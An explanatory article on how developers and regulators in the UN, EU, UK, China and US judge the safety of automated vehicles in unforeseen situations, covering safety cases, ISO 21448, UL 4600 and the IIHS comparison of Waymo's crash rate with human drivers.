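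Aurora, the driverless truck company, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that the vehicle drives proficiently, that it stays safe when parts fail, that the company finds and corrects safety problems, that the vehicle can withstand foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Aurora divides each of these into narrower claims until a test report or design document can support each one. In 2025, it declared the case complete for its route between Dallas and Houston and began driverless deliveries there. The outline contains the claims but not the evidence, so outsiders can look for missing topics but cannot judge the quality of the evidence.

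One narrow claim in a safety case might be that a truck stops for any solid object in its lane, including objects missing from its training data. At 105 kilometres an hour, a truck that starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 3 m/s² needs about 156 metres to stop. The developer could argue that the sensors detect solid objects at 200 metres without classifying them, and that the planner brakes for anything solid. The evidence might be track tests with ladders, tarpaulins and other objects that the developer kept out of the training data.

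If the tests also show that heavy rain cuts the detection distance to 120 metres, the claim is false in heavy rain, and the developer has to change either the truck or the claim. Limiting the speed to 90 kilometres an hour would reduce the stopping distance to about 117 metres. Some doubt remains about objects darker or flatter than any in the tests, and the developer has to explain why that risk is small enough.

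### Putting a number on untested situations

A simple formula can support this explanation:

R = u × f × s

Here u is the number of new kinds of event the fleet meets per mile, f is the share it handles unsafely, and s is the share of unsafe responses that injure someone. Suppose a fleet meets a new kind of event every 10,000 miles, handles one in 1,000 of them unsafely, and injures someone in one in 50 unsafe responses. With these invented numbers, new kinds of event cause one injury per 500 million miles. The developer compares this rate with a limit it set beforehand.

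Engineers can estimate u from the fleet's logs, but f is harder to establish. To show with 95% confidence that f is below one in 1,000, the fleet has to handle about 3,000 new kinds of event without an unsafe response, which would take 30 million miles in this example. After 300 such events, the developer could show only that f is below one in 100, and the upper limit on the injury rate would rise to one per 50 million miles.

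The calculation also depends on the developer judging each response correctly and, as with test miles, a software update weakens the older evidence.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

Older safety standards for vehicle electronics deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. NHTSA applied the same idea in its July warning about first responders, calling the failures a functional insufficiency.

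The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A parked van that the car passes safely in tests | A flooded road that the car has tried to cross |
| Unknown | A film set that nobody has tested, where the car would stop | A fallen load that nobody has tested, which the car would hit |

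Engineers can address a known hazardous scenario by improving the system or restricting where it drives. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios with varied simulations, road tests and reports from vehicles in service. When they find one, they can correct the system and retest it. ISO 21448 sets no universal limit on the hazards that may remain, so each developer has to choose and justify one.

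A software change can also move a scenario into a different category. Waymo was familiar with stopped school buses, but its August 2025 software release created a hazard around them that the company did not know about.

### What UL 4600 adds

The American standards organisation UL published UL 4600 in 2020, with Koopman as a leading author. It lists topics that a safety case has to address, such as unusual road users, maintenance and communication failures, but does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. The developer has to explain any permitted omission, and an independent assessor then reviews the case. This makes developers less likely to forget a topic, though a developer and an assessor can both overlook the same unfamiliar scene.

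UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in service. Suppose a truck company claims that its vehicles stop in a traffic lane no more than once per million miles. If they stop this way six times in 2 million miles, the claim is probably false, because a true rate of one per million would produce six or more stops only about 1.7% of the time. The company has to reopen that part of its safety case even if none of the stops led to a collision.

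Crashes reveal a problem only after harm has occurred, but near misses can give earlier warning. A European Commission presentation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports tests of near-miss indicators on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88.3%. An indicator based on distance would miss a car that enters a closed lane without coming near anyone.

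### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for automated driving rules in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that sets shared technical standards without automatic recognition of approvals. According to Electric Autonomy's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), 13 countries voted under the 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and Canada.

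Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. Under the United Nations depositary notice (2026), dated 30 July, members have six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation binds manufacturers only after a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country may adopt all or part of the text, or notify the forum that it cannot.

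UN News (2026) reports that the rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers have to test it in simulation, on tracks and on roads, submit a safety case, and monitor its performance after launch. According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits unforeseen situations, since a fixed test can include only scenes its designers foresaw, but it makes approval depend heavily on the assessor's judgement.

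The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for fallback, which avoids Koopman's objection to the word "minimal". The duty to report failures may have a gap, though. In an April 2026 comment on the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached this condition in an unsafe place. For example, a stop in front of a fire station might go unreported.

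Work on the rules continued after the vote. In October 2026, British officials raised open questions about the mitigated risk condition and suggested considering requirements for vehicles that do not receive the remote support they expect. They also listed requirements that had no matching assessment. Japan proposed a review of end-to-end models, whose decisions can be hard to reproduce after a crash. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA regards the rules as a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

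### The European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets binding European Union rules for fully automated vehicles that serve a defined area or a fixed route, and for automated valet parking. The 2022 text requires the system to handle "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its operational design domain. These include edge cases, which the regulation defines as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability.

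A manufacturer can foresee that cargo will fall from a lorry without foreseeing what the cargo will be. The general duty to avoid unreasonable risk covers scenes that nobody could reasonably foresee. Under the regulation, risk is unreasonable if its overall level is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

The regulation requires a vehicle to begin its fallback when it reaches the edge of its operating domain or a failure prevents it from driving. The vehicle should stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may leave only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the fallback is gone. The regulation does not specifically require a fallback when a working vehicle encounters an unfamiliar scene inside its domain, so the duty to handle critical scenarios has to cover that case.

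After a collision, the vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. This rule might not have prevented the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian, because reaching that condition can involve pulling over.

The 2022 text also forbids remote intervention operators from driving the vehicle. After a fallback, they can ask a stationary vehicle to move itself at up to 6 kilometres an hour. Tesla's last-resort remote driving at up to 10 mph would not comply with this wording.

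The European Commission amended these rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The changes took effect on 24 March 2026 and removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet* (2026). For other uses, the small-series limit is 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, Europalov reports.

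### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It calls for safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and their use improves road safety overall. If a user does not respond to a vehicle's request to take over, the vehicle must handle the situation safely. The full approval system was not yet operating in 2026, and the government planned to introduce it in the second half of 2027. IGARR's *Regulatorische Neuigkeiten aus der Automobilbranche* notes that companies in the UK may market only authorised vehicles as self-driving.

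China has allowed selected manufacturers to put Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on public roads through a pilot programme announced in November 2023. A 2021 opinion on market access from its industry ministry calls for a vehicle to recognise a system failure or an exit from its design conditions and to reach a minimal risk condition. Again, the opinion does not list an unfamiliar scene within those conditions as a trigger. In January 2026, China's delegate told the UN working party about a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

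### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve each model before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none measures how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, so it acts mainly after a vehicle has handled an unforeseen situation badly. States can also require their own permits, as California does.

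NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, its proposed oversight programme for automated vehicles, on 26 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). On 30 July, the agency announced work on the first federal performance standards for these vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND, which will gather data for the standards. NHTSA also gave Zoox a temporary exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

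The announcement created no performance standard. The federal regulatory agenda published that month lists an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on performance assessments, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). Agencies use such notices to collect views before proposing a rule. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that the group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety warned that the consortium should not replace binding requirements.

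NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. The update may include chapters on safety cases, work zones, emergency responders and remote assistance. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has separately called for mandatory safety management systems, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

The United States may find it hard to turn a safety case into a federal standard. The Vehicle Safety Act requires objective standards, so a manufacturer and NHTSA should get the same result from the same test. But two experts can reasonably disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. A fixed test avoids that problem, but manufacturers can train their vehicles to pass it. Hiding the test would prevent this, but manufacturers can hardly certify a vehicle against a test they haven't seen.

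| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Standard for unforeseen situations | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period still open | At least a competent driver's performance, supported by a safety case | Mitigated risk condition |
| European Union | In force, amended in March 2026 | Foreseeable critical scenarios, plus no unreasonable overall risk | Stop in the safest possible place |
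| United Kingdom | Act passed, full system planned for 2027 | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Deal safely with a user who does not take over |
| China | Pilot programme, with a national regulation based on the UN draft | Set through pilot approvals | Minimal risk condition after failure or domain exit |
| United States | No federal standard for driving performance | Recalls after a defect appears | No specific federal requirement |

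### Waymo's crash rate

Once vehicles are in service, developers can compare the predictions in their safety cases with the results. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published the most detailed independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

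The data cover 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The human drivers in the comparison group drove about 222 billion miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for the human drivers.

The figures for human drivers came from police reports, but companies also have to report minor incidents that most people would never take to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts and estimated which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, for example, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, they kept 22%.

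Some of these judgements could be wrong, but an error large enough to reverse the result is unlikely. Waymo had 64 counted police-reportable crashes and would have needed about 203 to match the human rate. Accounting only for random variation, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. Across all four cities, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

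IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 79% reduction Waymo found over its first 56.7 million driverless miles (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo's study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the cities it serves, using police data adjusted for unreported injury crashes. The similar results suggest that Waymo's choice of method did not produce the reduction. But the two studies cover mostly the same miles, so they are not fully independent evidence.

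Neither study shows how safe other companies' cars are, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading each crash report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. The IIHS data end in 2024, before Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods and freeway construction zones, so they describe earlier software and operating conditions.

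### What the average leaves out

Deaths are too rare to measure a fleet's death rate reliably from a sample of 50 million miles. At the average US rate, about 0.55 deaths would be expected over that distance, so a fleet could easily have none even if its risk of fatal crashes were no lower than average.

Rare defects are also hard to detect from a crash rate. Cruise estimated that the fault behind its San Francisco crash would add 0.01 to 0.1 crashes per million miles to a rate of 1.28. Even the larger figure is well within the random variation in Waymo's rate.

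An average can hide very poor driving in exceptional scenes. Suppose such scenes make up one mile in 1,000, and human drivers crash equally often in them and elsewhere. If an automated car crashes 70% less often than people on ordinary roads but ten times as often in exceptional scenes, its crash rate relative to theirs is

0.999 × 0.3 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.31

Overall, the car has about 69% fewer crashes. The much worse performance in exceptional scenes changes the result by only one percentage point.

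Streetsblog notes that crash statistics leave out harm that involves no crash, such as when cars block cycle lanes or emergency responders, or pass school buses illegally. The 11 closed-lane events in Waymo's November 2026 recall caused no collisions, so they would not have raised its crash rate. A rate per mile also does not show whether failures happen one at a time or across a whole city at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

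### Is a better average enough?

The argument for judging automated vehicles mainly by their average record starts with the harm that human drivers cause. Jonathan Adkins, who leads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues that consistent data over millions of miles should count for more than a viral video or an isolated incident. Based on the IIHS rates, Waymo's cars have about 2.8 fewer police-reportable crashes per million miles than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, that would be about 11 fewer crashes a week, if the difference still holds and each robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one. Delaying deployment to test rare situations could therefore cause more crashes than it prevents.

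Streetsblog's article argues for separate tests in which manufacturers identify conditions where ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or temporary street changes, and then demonstrate what the vehicle will do. A car that is safer on average can still block an ambulance, and the people harmed may not be those who benefit from fewer ordinary crashes.

Those who would judge self-driving vehicles by their average safety can reply that human drivers don't have to prove they can handle a flood or a film set to get a licence. There is also always another exceptional situation to add to the list, so a regulator who demanded proof for each one could keep out a safer system indefinitely. This is a strong objection to requiring proof for every situation, but a weaker one to testing for situations that any city fleet will meet, such as fires and officers directing traffic.

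Advocates of separate tests reasonably object to the comparison with human drivers, because one confused person usually affects one car, while a software error can affect thousands on the same day. Separate tests also don't have to stop existing services. While the developer corrects a specific weakness, a regulator could let the fleet continue where its record is good and restrict it only in the conditions where that weakness is dangerous.

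EU rules compare overall risk with manual driving but also require the system to handle critical scenarios, and the UK's principles cover both the standard of driving and the effect on road safety. Combining the two tests fits the evidence better than using either alone. Waymo's record is a good reason to let comparable software keep driving in comparable conditions. It is much weaker support for driving on freeways or in snow, where the developer needs separate evidence of how the car drives and where it can safely stop.
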